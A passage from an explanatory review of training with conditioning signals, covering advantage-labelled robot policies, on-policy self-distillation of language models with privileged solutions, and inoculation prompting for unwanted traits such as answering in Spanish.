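The policy receives this estimate as text, "Advantage: positive" if it exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Training omits the text 30% of the time. During some attempts, people took over the controls to correct mistakes, and Amin and colleagues labeled all of these corrections positive, assuming that experts make good ones. At deployment, the text is always "Advantage: positive".

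They usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's recent experience counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they lowered the share to 10%. A rarer label has a stronger effect, as with quality labels for text.

Guidance could also strengthen the label's effect. Amin and colleagues relied mainly on the threshold because strong guidance pushed the actions toward the limits of what the model had learned, which could make the robot's movements too aggressive. Where guidance was useful, they kept its scale between 1.5 and 2.5.

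The robots folded laundry, made double espressos on a commercial machine and assembled cardboard boxes. On the espresso task and the hardest laundry test, which used button-up shirts, training on the robot's own attempts and the corrections more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with fine-tuning on demonstrations. Success rates were above 90% on every task except folding button-up shirts. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which it often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

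These gains come from the new data as well as from the labels. On the T-shirt task, Amin and colleagues used the same data to test PPO and a method that gives good actions more weight in the training loss. Both achieved far fewer successes per hour than the method with labels. This favours the labels, but the two alternatives started from a model that had never trained with labels, so the earlier training may explain part of the difference.

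Other robot developers have adopted the recipe. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applied it to humanoid robots for shops, with the same 30% dropout and positive label for corrections. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a system that came first in the online round of a laundry-folding competition. That system also trained more often on high-advantage actions, because the positive label alone does not exclude every bad action.

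### Guidance with a binary label

The recipe builds on CFGRL, which Frans, Park and colleagues introduced in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025). CFGRL labels an action as good if its estimated advantage is at least zero, blanks the label 10% of the time, and uses guidance to exaggerate the effect of the good label. Frans and colleagues prove that multiplying a policy's action probabilities by a non-negative, non-decreasing function of the advantage can't lower the expected return. The proof assumes exact advantages and exact sampling.

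In theory, guidance raises this function to a power equal to the guidance scale. But CFGRL's function is 1 for good actions and 0 for the rest, and raising either number to a positive power leaves it unchanged. The ideal policy is therefore the same at every positive scale. Frans and colleagues acknowledge this, yet they found that changing the scale can improve performance. A likely reason is that guidance works on actions that still contain noise. A partly denoised action could still turn out good or bad, so its probability of a good label is between 0 and 1, and raising that probability to a power changes it.

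CFGRL can also use a goal as the signal, without estimating values. In training, the goal is a state that the robot reached later in the recording. As in success conditioning, imitation multiplies each action's probability by its chance of reaching the goal. Guidance raises that chance to a power. In the earlier slot-machine example, a policy that imitated successes pulled the better arm only 50.5% of the time. A guidance scale of 10 would raise this to 55%.

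Frans and colleagues tested goals as the conditioning signal on 24 simulated tasks, using a scale of 3. Success rose from 4% to 30% in a giant maze and from 13% to 37% on a task where a robot arm uses camera images to move a cube. On several of the hardest puzzles, success stayed at or near zero. A developer can try many scales on one trained model, but methods that weight the training loss require a new training run for each setting.

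### Labels that barely change the action

Guidance and thresholds can only help if the policy responds to its label. Zhou and Levine (2026) checked whether it does in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, using 20 simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves cubes, handles several objects or solves a puzzle. They gave the policy the advantage as a number, following a method Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2019.

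The training gradient, which is the direction in which training changes the network, was almost the same with random labels as with the true ones (cosine similarity close to 1). Raising the requested advantage from a low value for the state (the 10th percentile) to a high one (the 90th) changed the actions less than half as much as drawing new random noise did. Requesting a higher advantage also had practically no effect on the success rate.

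A transformer with more than twice as many parameters didn't solve the problem. Its actions varied more with the label, but its gradient was still insensitive to the label, and its success rate was no better.

Policies probably ignore advantage labels because, in the training data, the labels add little information that the state doesn't already provide. A robot arm almost never returns to exactly the same position, so the recordings usually contain one action per state. A network that has learned which action goes with each state has little left to learn from the label. Zhou and Levine similarly argue that the policy has few examples of how its action should change when the request changes and the state does not.

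### When the scene gives the task away

Written instructions can be redundant in the same way. If every training scene with a cabinet comes with the instruction to open it, the robot doesn't need the instruction to know what to do. In *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a policy trained with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time over 24 simulated tasks, while one trained with camera images alone succeeded 44.6% of the time.

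In another set of tasks, the same scene could come with different instructions, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. The policy without instructions fell to 9.8% on these tasks, while the policy with instructions reached 97.4%. So a policy can learn to follow instructions when the data requires it. The similar scores in the first test show that instructions were hardly necessary there, but they don't show how much the first policy used them.

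Lian and colleagues explain this with an inequality. The information that an instruction adds about the action can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the policy has seen the scene. If the scene determines the instruction, no uncertainty remains, so the instruction adds no information about the action. Their remedy adds a reward for internal representations of the action that make the instruction easier to predict than it is from the scene alone. On a test in unfamiliar scenes, this raised the average success rate from 55.2% to 66.5%.

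Guidance has little effect when the signal is redundant, because the predictions with and without it are nearly the same. This may partly explain why Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ACG*, found that guidance on the instruction raised success on 24 kitchen tasks only from 32.6% to 35.0%. They also warn that this kind of guidance can be unstable, since small changes in wording can change the actions a lot. Success was higher (39.3%) when they guided the policy away from a deliberately damaged copy of itself that moved jerkily.

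### Matching a request or exceeding it

A numerical label has a further drawback, even for a policy that responds to it perfectly. Suppose the label y is the true advantage A plus normally distributed noise with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, requesting y multiplies the behaviour policy's probability of each action by a weight proportional to

exp(−(y − A)² / 2σ²).

If the requested advantage is 1 and the variance is 1, actions with advantages of 0 and 2 both get 0.61 times the weight of an action with the requested advantage. Guidance multiplies the exponent by the guidance scale, so at scale 3 both get 0.22 times the weight. Stronger guidance brings the policy closer to the requested advantage and penalises actions above it as much as actions equally far below it. A developer can request a higher advantage, but only within the range of the data.

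Zhou and Levine solve this with contrastive guidance, which uses the difference between a prediction with a high label, y₊, and one with a low label, y₋. The logarithms of the two weights differ by

[(y₋ − A)² − (y₊ − A)²] / 2σ² = A · (y₊ − y₋)/σ² + constant.

The A² terms cancel, so the difference increases linearly with the advantage. Adding w times this difference to the unconditional prediction gives each action a weight proportional to exp(A/β), where 1/β = w(y₊ − y₋)/σ². The table uses labels of 1 and −1, a variance of 1 and w = 0.5, so β = 1.

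| Advantage of the action | Weight when requesting 1 | Weight with contrastive guidance |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 7.39 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 20.09 |

The weights exp(A/β) define the policy with the highest average advantage after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the behaviour policy. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The developer also doesn't have to request an extreme advantage, because two ordinary labels are enough.

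The derivation holds for finished actions and exact predictions. During sampling, the actions still contain noise, so the method only approximates its target, as ordinary guidance does. A very large w usually worsens performance.

### Residual networks and imagined actions

Contrastive guidance needs a policy that responds to its label, so Zhou and Levine also changed the training. One network learns to predict actions without the label. A second, the residual network, receives the label and learns a correction to that prediction. Since the first network already predicts what it can from the state alone, training can focus the second on the label's effect.

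They also had the unconditional policy generate seven imagined actions for each recorded state. The value networks estimated the advantages of these actions, and the training procedure rescaled all eight estimates, including the one for the recorded action, relative to each other. The policy then trained on all eight actions with their labels. Because the same state appeared with different actions and different labels, the label carried information that the state didn't.

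Both changes made the policy more responsive and more successful, and combining them worked best. But nobody has tried the imagined actions, so their labels depend entirely on the value networks. Amin and colleagues couldn't use the method without changing it, because their value network scores situations rather than individual actions.

Zhou and Levine tested the full method, Advantage Guidance, on the original 20 tasks and on six more with near-expert demonstrations. The table gives success rates in percent. EDP trains a policy directly to maximise the estimated value of its actions.

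| Tasks | Plain numerical label | CFGRL | EDP | Advantage Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube (5 tasks) | 91.8 | 84.9 | 99.0 | 94.9 |
| Two cubes (5) | 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| Several objects (5) | 91.5 | 92.9 | 73.8 | 86.0 |
| Puzzle (5) | 2.9 | 1.5 | 63.8 | 79.3 |
| Demonstrations (6) | 56.0 | 69.4 | 68.6 | 83.1 |
| Average over all 26 | 49.2 | 50.7 | 62.4 | 70.7 |

On the original 20 tasks, almost all of Advantage Guidance's gain over a plain label comes from the five puzzle tasks. On the other 15, it averages 62.9%, compared with 61.9% for the plain label. So a policy that barely responds to its label can still do well on some tasks. Advantage Guidance also scored only 38.0% on one of the tasks with several objects, where the plain label scored 79.7%.

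After the changes to training, sampling with contrastive guidance, with ordinary guidance, or by simply requesting a high advantage gave similar results on the original 20 tasks. Contrastive guidance was clearly better on the six demonstration tasks, where the recorded actions were less varied and requests for a high advantage could easily fall outside the data.

Zhou and Levine criticise CFGRL because a binary label discards information about how good an action is. The results mostly support this criticism, though CFGRL did best on the tasks with several objects. On three of the six demonstration tasks, CFGRL's best guidance scale was the highest one they tried, so it might have done better with a higher scale.

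A simpler alternative is to sample several actions from an ordinary policy and carry out the one with the highest estimated value. With enough samples, this slightly outperformed Advantage Guidance on the original tasks but not on the demonstration tasks. It also needs much more computation at deployment.

### ALIGN

*ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that pipelines like the one behind π*0.6 weaken the label at two points. The first is the threshold, because subtracting one value estimate from another can amplify their errors, and a small error near the threshold reverses the label. The second is the text prompt, because the label must pass through a large vision-language network before reaching the network that produces the movements.

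ALIGN replaces the value estimates with a classifier that compares two camera frames and directly predicts "positive" or "negative". The classifier learns from ordinary demonstrations, on the assumption that the robot makes steady progress in them. A pair of frames counts as positive if the second comes more than 30 frames after the first. The predicted label then goes into every layer of the network that produces the robot's movements.

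For each of two tasks on real robots, Wang and colleagues recorded 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 with deliberate mistakes and recoveries. The table shows success rates over 30 attempts. Every method except the one in the first row used both sets of recordings.

| Training | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
|---|---|---|
| No label, ordinary demonstrations only | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| No label | 50.0% | 3.3% |
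| Threshold in the style of π*0.6, label as text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Best earlier threshold method, label as text | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| Direct classifier, label as text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Direct classifier, label in every layer (ALIGN) | 90.0% | 56.7% |

On the key task, ALIGN succeeded 17 times and the best earlier method 10 times, a difference that could be due to chance. The classifier's labels on that task were only slightly more accurate than those from the π*0.6-style threshold, with F1 scores (which penalise both missed and false positives) of 89.9% and 88.5%. The comparison tested the labelling method on a small dataset, not Physical Intelligence's full system. Wang and colleagues note that their labels measure progress over time, which is not the same as the quality of an action.

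The same connection also helped when policies ignored instructions. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of a policy on three tasks, one with written instructions alone and one that also received a task label in every layer. Adding the label raised success from 0% to 73.3% for unscrewing a bottle cap, from 26.7% to 80.0% for stacking bowls, and from 0% to 50.0% for hanging a key.

However, a direct connection isn't always enough. Zhou and Levine's plain policy received the label in every layer and still barely responded to it. The recordings may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues deliberately included mistakes and recoveries, so similar situations came with both good and bad movements, and the label helped tell them apart. Zhou and Levine had to create that contrast with imagined actions.

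### Labelling or filtering

A developer could also use the quality estimates to delete the worse data. In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared deleting data with labelling it on three vision-language-action models. They trained each model on 5,000 human demonstrations in simulation, fine-tuned it on 24 other tasks and tested it 1,200 times. The labels rated progress from 1 to 5, over either a whole demonstration or 10 frames. At deployment, they requested a 5. The table gives success rates for one of the two measures of progress.

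| Model | No labels | Labels for whole demonstrations | Labels for short stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.4% | 58.0% | 54.5% |
| SmolVLA | 5.1% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| X-VLA | 25.8% | 27.8% | 25.8% |

Only SmolVLA's gain from whole-demonstration labels is clearly larger than chance variation. Labels for short stretches are closer to advantages, but they helped little or not at all, possibly because an estimate from 10 frames is noisier than an average over a whole demonstration.

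With SmolVLA, labels generally worked better than keeping only the best half of the data. But filtering worked better with X-VLA in all four comparisons that used the same measure of progress and the same length of recording.

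## Can a model keep what it learned from information it will not see again?

A robot policy trained with advantage labels still needs a label at deployment, even if that label is always "positive". A developer can instead treat the signal as privileged information, giving it only to a teacher model and training a student model that never needs it. MeCo's cooldown serves a similar purpose with a single model.

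The idea goes back to Vapnik and Vashist (2009). In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of recent work, Robert and Qader (2026) explain that this early method used the extra information only to identify difficult training examples. For instance, a program learning to read X-rays might use surgeons' reports during training but not need them afterward. If a report reveals that an X-ray was misleading, the program shouldn't change its rules much to fit that X-ray.

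Robot developers have used privileged information more directly. In *Learning by Cheating*, one program learned to drive with access to the exact position of everything around the car, and a second program, which had only a camera, then learned to imitate it. This worked because the camera image contains most of the information the first program had. RMA, a method for walking robots, trains the second program to estimate the hidden information from the robot's recent experience. For example, the way the robot's legs have just moved can show that the ground is slippery.

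### The imitation gap

Imitation can fail when the student has no such evidence. Suppose a player must choose between two doors. The safe door gives 10 points and the other gives nothing. The player can first look through a window to see which door is safe, but loses 1 point for looking.

The safe door is on the left in half of the games and on the right in the other half. A teacher who knows which door is safe walks straight to it. A student who learns from this teacher but can't tell the games apart chooses each door half of the time and averages 5 points. Looking through the window first would earn 9 points, but the student doesn't learn to look because the teacher never does.

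Weihs and colleagues (2021) call this problem the imitation gap. More demonstrations don't help. Letting the student play and asking the teacher for advice at every step doesn't help either, because at the start of each game the teacher always recommends a door. A student that learned from its own points could discover the window by trying it.

Robert and Qader conclude that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it at deployment. The door example shows that this condition may not be enough. The student can find out which door is safe, but only through an action that the teacher has no reason to take.

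### One language model as teacher and student

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, used privileged information to train language models in mathematics. Their method, on-policy self-distillation, uses one model in both roles. "On-policy" means that the student learns from its own attempts:

1. The student receives a problem and writes up to 1,024 tokens of an answer.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives the same problem with a worked solution and an instruction to reason for itself. It writes nothing. At each position in the student's attempt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token.
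3. The program calculates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities at each position and averages it over the attempt.
4. Training changes the student to reduce this average.

Because the student trains on text it generates itself, it avoids exposure bias. It also gets much more detailed feedback than it would under GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method for language models. GRPO samples several attempts at each problem and gives every token in an attempt the same credit, based on whether the final answer was correct.

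Zhao and colleagues raised the score of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, from 36.7% to 43.9% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. The 43.9% was the best score during training, and the final score was 41.1%. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

Other researchers have had mixed results. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, trained three models for 50 steps with each method on the same mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy over four competition tests, with eight attempts per problem.

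| Model | Before training | Self-distillation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.0% | 38.0% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.3% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.1% | 60.8% | 63.4% |

Self-distillation used less than 1% of GRPO's computing time, but it improved only the smallest model.

### The best possible student

Write z for what the student can see, which is the problem and the attempt so far. Write r for the hidden solution and a for the next token. The teacher predicts q(a | z, r), and the student predicts p(a | z). The teacher's average prediction over all the solutions that could go with z is

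q̄(a | z) = Σ P(r | z) · q(a | z, r).

For any student, we can split the logarithm in the KL divergence into two parts:

log(q/p) = log(q/q̄) + log(q̄/p).

We then average both sides over the hidden solutions and the teacher's tokens. The last part doesn't depend on r, so averaging it over r gives a divergence from q̄:

average KL(q ‖ p) = average KL(q ‖ q̄) + KL(q̄ ‖ p).

The first term on the right doesn't contain the student's prediction, so training the student can't reduce it. The second term is zero only when p equals q̄, so the best student matches the teacher's average. The remaining loss is the conditional mutual information between the next token and the hidden solution, the same information gap that separates predictions with and without any conditioning signal. In the door example, the teacher's average is half left and half right, and the remaining loss is 1 bit.

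*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves this result and explains its limits. Real training caps each token's contribution to the loss, so it doesn't minimise exactly this quantity. Each training problem also comes with one fixed solution, which a sufficiently capable student might work out from the problem. A student could also memorise the solution, which would lower the loss on the training problems without making the student better at new ones.

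### A perfect teacher who teaches nothing

*PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which a teacher's success can mean little for the student. The task is to write a sequence of coin flips that is all heads or all tails. The student starts by choosing each flip at random, so with ten flips it succeeds on average once in 512 attempts.

The teacher sees the student's complete attempt and predicts the same result as the attempt's last coin at every position. If that coin was heads, the teacher would write ten heads, so it always succeeds.

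But when the student chooses its third coin, it can't infer anything about the tenth from the first two. Over many attempts, the teacher recommends heads half of the time and tails half of the time, whatever the student has written so far. The student already does this, so even perfect training changes nothing. The remaining loss is 1 bit per coin, and the student still succeeds once in 512 attempts.

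The student could solve the task without hidden information by repeating its first coin, but the teacher's feedback never favours this simple rule.

Feng and colleagues also prove when a teacher can help. At each position, the teacher's average prediction may favour some tokens more than the student's current prediction does. A small move toward the teacher helps if, over the student's attempts, the favoured tokens make the student more likely to succeed when it continues on its own. In the coin example, the teacher's average doesn't favour any token.

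### When does the teacher know more?

To measure the value of the hidden solution, Hossain and colleagues cut off the student's attempts at various points and let the original model continue them with different kinds of help. The table shows how often it reached the correct answer.

| Help given | Failed attempts, 1.7B model | Failed attempts, 4B model | Successful attempts, 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
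| Worked solution | 77% | 67% | 99% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% | 98% |
| Solution to another problem | 32% | 37% | 91% |
| None (the student) | 37% | 50% | 95% |

The worked solution helps most when the student's attempt was going to fail, which is also when the teacher relies most on information the student won't have. About 70% of the attempts used in self-distillation never reached a correct answer, mostly because they hit the length limit. Most of the teacher's feedback therefore applied to text where the student was least able to imitate the teacher.

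The larger model needed the solution less and also gained less from training. Self-distillation raised the average score over three competition tests by 3.1 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 2.0 points at 4 billion and 0.1 points at 8 billion.

### How much of the gain comes from the solution?

The teacher and student often differ in more than the information they are given. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering or answer directly. In Zhao and colleagues' original set-up, the teacher used the reasoning mode while the student answered directly. The student could therefore improve by learning to reason more like the teacher, even if the teacher's access to the solution contributed nothing.

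Li and colleagues tested this on three Qwen3 models, which averaged 53.5% accuracy in reasoning mode before training. Self-distillation raised the average to 56.2% when the teacher had the solution and the teacher and student used different modes. It still reached 55.4% when they used different modes but the teacher didn't have the solution. When the teacher had the solution but both used reasoning mode, accuracy fell to 50.7%. So most of the gain seems to come from the difference in mode.

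Another experiment, with both roles in the same mode, replaced the solution with one for an unrelated problem. With attempts of up to 256 tokens, accuracy across five models rose by 0.9 points with the right solution, but fell by 0.7 with the unrelated one and by 3.7 with only the correct final answer. With attempts of up to 1,024 tokens, the right solution and the unrelated one both lowered accuracy by 1.0 points. In a separate test on Qwen3-1.7B, giving the teacher wrong answers worked at least as well as giving it correct ones.

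*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) compares six descriptions of the same solutions, from the answer alone to a full record of the reasoning. During training, the teacher reasoned at length and the student answered directly. The table shows how much Qwen3-1.7B improved on new problems of the same kind when tested in reasoning mode.

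| What the teacher received | Improvement in points |
|---|---|
| Problem only | 1.8 |
| Another problem's answer | 1.7 |
| Correct answer | 2.4 |
| Polished solution | 3.1 |
| Full record of the reasoning | 2.4 |

Training with the polished solution raised the score by 1.3 points more than training without a solution, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Zhang and colleagues corrected for making six comparisons. In SmolLM3-3B, a model from another developer, the full record added 2.0 points halfway through training, but by the end the model scored lower than before training, with or without the record.

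### Leaked solutions

In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) noticed that a trained student sometimes referred to a solution it didn't have. In one answer, it calculated a result and then changed course because "the reference solution says 'No'". As they trained an 8-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, such references became steadily more common over 100 steps. Accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. In tests reported in *CEPO* (2026), self-distillation and a closely related method left the model below its original accuracy on four of five benchmarks.

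Yang and colleagues blame the part of the loss that training can't remove. Each solution pulls the student in a slightly different direction. These pulls cancel out on average, but each training step uses only a few examples. Early on, the student is far from the teacher's average, so the useful part of the training signal is stronger. Once the student gets close, the solution-specific pulls dominate. In their account, these pulls build up until the student has learned accidental links between problems and solutions.

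The mathematics of the average is correct, but it doesn't show that the noise causes the leak. Text is partly unpredictable, so ordinary language-model training can't reduce the loss to zero either, and each example pushes the model toward one particular continuation. Yet this doesn't normally make a model cite documents it hasn't seen.

The phrase "the reference solution" may have a simpler source. Every teacher has a reference solution in its input, so it can give the phrase a fairly high probability whichever solution it receives. Even a perfectly trained student would then learn to write the phrase, because it is part of the teacher's average prediction. More data wouldn't help in that case, but removing such phrases from the teacher's predictions might.

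### Lost hesitation and collapse

Another explanation is that having the answer makes the teacher more confident, so it gives lower probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often come before a model checks its work or tries another approach. A student that imitates this confidence may stop checking its work, although it still needs to. Robert and Qader cite experiments by Kaur and colleagues in which self-distillation lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 17% of its original value.

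The student may also come to use fewer methods. Nicolicioiu and colleagues gave the teacher one of the student's own correct attempts as an example. Qwen3-8B's success rate on a single attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The example is more likely to show a method the student already uses often, so training makes that method even more common, and rarer correct methods disappear.

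Zhang and colleagues found evidence against hesitation as the main cause. In Qwen3-1.7B, the teacher lowered the probability of hesitation words whether the student wrote short direct answers or long reasoning. Yet training on the short answers improved the model, while training on the long ones made it worse. When they weakened the training signal at hesitation words, the student used those words about as often as before.

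The paper attributes the different outcomes to the kind of text the teacher has to judge. The experiment can't show which feature of that text is responsible, because the long attempts differed in both mode and length, and training covered only their first 1,024 tokens.

The effect of self-distillation also depends on the starting model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a basic 4-billion-parameter model on worked mathematics, which gave it an accuracy of 34.7%. Self-distillation then reduced its accuracy to 2.0%, and the share of answers in the required format fell from 89% to 3%. GRPO, applied to the same fine-tuned model, left accuracy at 33.7%. Self-distillation reduced the accuracy of the released Qwen3-4B, which had much more training, only from 62.3% to 57.9%.

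Hossain and colleagues examined the cap on each token's contribution to the loss, which may cause some of the damage independently of hidden information. A token reaches the cap when the teacher assigns it a much higher probability than the student does, so capped tokens are often the ones the student most needs to learn. Once a token is past the cap, making it more likely no longer lowers the loss, and the remaining terms push its score down. In their experiments, about 30% of positions had at least one capped token.

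### Giving the teacher a weaker hint

If a complete solution makes the teacher too hard to imitate, the developer can give the teacher less information. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Yu and colleagues in which a large model taught a smaller one. On a test of Chinese exam questions, the student scored 59.5% when the teacher had the final answer, 63.0% when the teacher had no extra information, and 71.3% when the teacher had step-by-step hints without the calculations.

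A hint can also build on the student's own attempt. Kara and Ersoy had a separate model copy the correct steps of an attempt and rewrite only the wrong ones. A student whose teacher saw this correction scored 5.3 points higher than one whose teacher saw the standard solution. The correction changes the teacher's predictions mainly where the student went wrong, whereas a standard solution changes them throughout, even at steps that were already right. But this method requires a model that can find the mistakes.

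The amount of information in a hint doesn't predict the result well. The final answer is the shortest hint. It worked worst for Li and colleagues and for Yu and colleagues, but not for Zhang and colleagues. Robert and Qader rank hints by how directly they give away the solution, but acknowledge that the evidence only partly supports their ranking.

### Hiding parts of the solution

A teacher that sees only one solution can also favour that solution's method when several would work. In theory, the developer could average the predictions of teachers that had seen different solutions, but few problems come with more than one. *MASS* (Liu, Noroozi and Madhow, 2026) instead makes several copies of one solution, hides different parts of each at random, and averages the teacher's predictions. The student follows this average less closely where the copies give unreliable results.

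A test measured the probability that the teacher assigned to a different correct solution to the same problem. Hiding parts of one copy made little difference, but averaging over several copies raised that probability considerably.

The table gives average accuracy on three competition tests. RLSD is Yang and colleagues' own remedy, described below.

| Model | Before training | Self-distillation | RLSD | MASS |
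|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0% | 41.2% | 44.9% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 62.7% | 65.3% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.0% | 69.0% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 61.3% | 63.1% | 65.6% | 68.1% |

The student also kept using words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which gradually disappeared under ordinary self-distillation.

In these tests, ordinary self-distillation improved Qwen3-8B by 3.0 points. Hossain and colleagues measured a gain of 0.1 points for the same model, and Li and colleagues measured a loss of 3.3. The training settings and some of the tests differed, but the range of results is larger than MASS's lead over RLSD, so a small difference between two remedies in one paper may not appear in others.

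### Relying less on the teacher

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, keep the privileged information but follow the teacher less closely where the two roles disagree. They assume that a large disagreement means the teacher is relying on something the student can't know. At each token, the student learns to match a target proportional to

(teacher's probability)^(1−α) × (student's probability)^α.

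The number α grows with the disagreement, up to 0.15. The formula is the same as for guidance with a scale slightly below 1.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained on science questions averaged 65.1% accuracy with DemoPSD, 63.4% with SDPO and 60.5% with GRPO. SDPO is a form of self-distillation, and its teacher in this experiment received a correct attempt by the student. The difference between DemoPSD and SDPO was larger on GPQA, a harder test that wasn't part of the training, where DemoPSD scored 54.4% and SDPO 46.5%. SDPO's chemistry score on GPQA fell from 40.5% to 28.6% during training.

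The method needs careful tuning. The researchers chose how strongly α responds to disagreement separately for each subject, and the gain in biology disappeared with another setting. Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of a leak, because a teacher also disagrees with the student when it corrects a real mistake, and the method weakens that correction too.

RLSD, which Yang and colleagues proposed, limits the teacher's role further. As in GRPO, the correctness of the final answer determines whether training makes an attempt's tokens more or less likely. The teacher adjusts only the size of the change. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.5, the change is up to 1.2 times its usual size in a correct attempt and 0.83 times in a wrong one. Limits on this factor prevent extreme changes. RLSD raised the starting model's average accuracy on five image-and-text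 tests by 4.7 points.

### Learning only from successful attempts

Hossain and colleagues found that the teacher and student were almost equally good at continuing attempts that had already succeeded. Their method, OASIS, therefore samples eight attempts at each problem and trains only on the shortest correct one. The teacher receives another attempt at the same problem, usually an unsuccessful one, instead of a worked solution. The developer needs only the final answers, to check which attempts are correct.

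The improvements from OASIS were 3.6, 3.8 and 3.2 points for the three model sizes, compared with 3.1, 2.0 and 0.1 for ordinary self-distillation. In another comparison, where ordinary self-distillation had more training and about four times as many problems, OASIS led by only 0.1 points at 4 billion parameters and 1.0 at 8 billion. So OASIS makes better use of each problem and doesn't need written solutions, but it has to generate many more attempts.

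A teacher given a failed attempt can still improve a student, possibly because the teacher uses the reasoning mode. At 1.7 billion parameters, the instructions for that mode accounted for 55% of the difference between teacher and student, and the content of the worked solution for only 30%. Knowing which attempts were correct doesn't explain the improvement, because GRPO used the same final answers and gained at most 0.6 points.

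### Training the teacher as well

The methods so far mostly take the teacher's behaviour as given. Feng and colleagues train the teacher to be easier to learn from. Their teacher receives the worked solution and the student's complete attempt. If the attempt was correct, the teacher learns to predict what the student would have done. If it was wrong, the teacher learns to find successful continuations while staying close to the student's own predictions.

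On Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary self-distillation averaged 42.8% on three competition tests. Showing the teacher the complete attempt gave 43.4%, and training the teacher without showing it the attempt gave 42.9%. Making both changes gave 48.4%. These scores are averages over three training runs. In a single run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the full method gained only 0.8 points.

In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) train a teacher and a student at the same time, on tasks such as planning a trip or helping a customer with an order. Many leading models hide their reasoning but show their actions, such as looking up a customer's details. A weaker model can use a record of those actions as privileged information. The researchers tried full records, lists of only the action names, and short hints that the weaker model wrote itself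 after reading a successful record.

In their method, π-Distill, one network plays both roles. The teacher attempts the task with the hint and learns to maximise

reward − β · KL(teacher ‖ student),

where β sets the penalty for acting in ways the student would find unlikely. The student learns from the same attempts without seeing the hint, and gives more weight to those that earned a high reward. Training the teacher first and the student afterwards worked less well in early experiments. A developer would also have to decide which version of the teacher to use, because a teacher that has become very good with hints may be difficult to imitate.

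π-Distill beat the usual combination of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, even when that combination had access to the stronger model's full reasoning. A related method, in which the student makes the attempts and the teacher's predictions only add a penalty, did so in some cases. Both methods include the reward for completing the task, so the student doesn't learn from the teacher's preferences alone.

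In the door example, the penalty could change what the teacher does. If the student usually looks through the window first, a teacher that walks straight to the safe door is penalized for acting differently. With a high enough β, the teacher does better if it looks first too, and its attempts then show a method the student can use. But one of them has to try looking through the window before either can learn to do so.

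## Can unwanted behaviour be tied to a training prompt and left behind?

Developers usually want a model to keep what it learned from a training signal after the signal is gone, but with inoculation prompting they want it to lose part of what it learned. When training examples show an unwanted behaviour, the developer adds a prompt that asks for that behaviour. The developer leaves the prompt out at deployment and hopes that the model will drop the behaviour but keep the useful things it learned.

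In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model showed both habits, even on unrelated questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish without that prompt, but still often wrote in capitals. A prompt about capitals had the opposite effect. This method needed only one description of the unwanted habit, whereas the markers that Korbak and colleagues used required a classifier to judge every sentence.

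The separation wasn't perfect. GPT-4.1 learned to write in capital letters less well with the Spanish prompt than without it. In a repeat with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, 75% of the answers were in English and in capital letters when the test prompt asked for concise answers, but only 35% were when it didn't.

### Why asking for a trait can stop a model from learning it

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising. A model told to speak Spanish is already likely to answer in Spanish, so training on Spanish answers does little to change its default behaviour. The instruction doesn't make capitals any more likely, so the model still learns to use them.

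In another experiment, they first taught a model to speak German as "Alice" and Spanish as "Bob", then fine-tuned it on German answers. If the prompt in this second stage was "You are a helpful assistant", Bob started speaking German too. If it was "You are Alice", Bob kept speaking Spanish. Without the first stage, the Alice prompt didn't stop Bob from speaking German, so the prompt seems to work because of what the model already associates with Alice.

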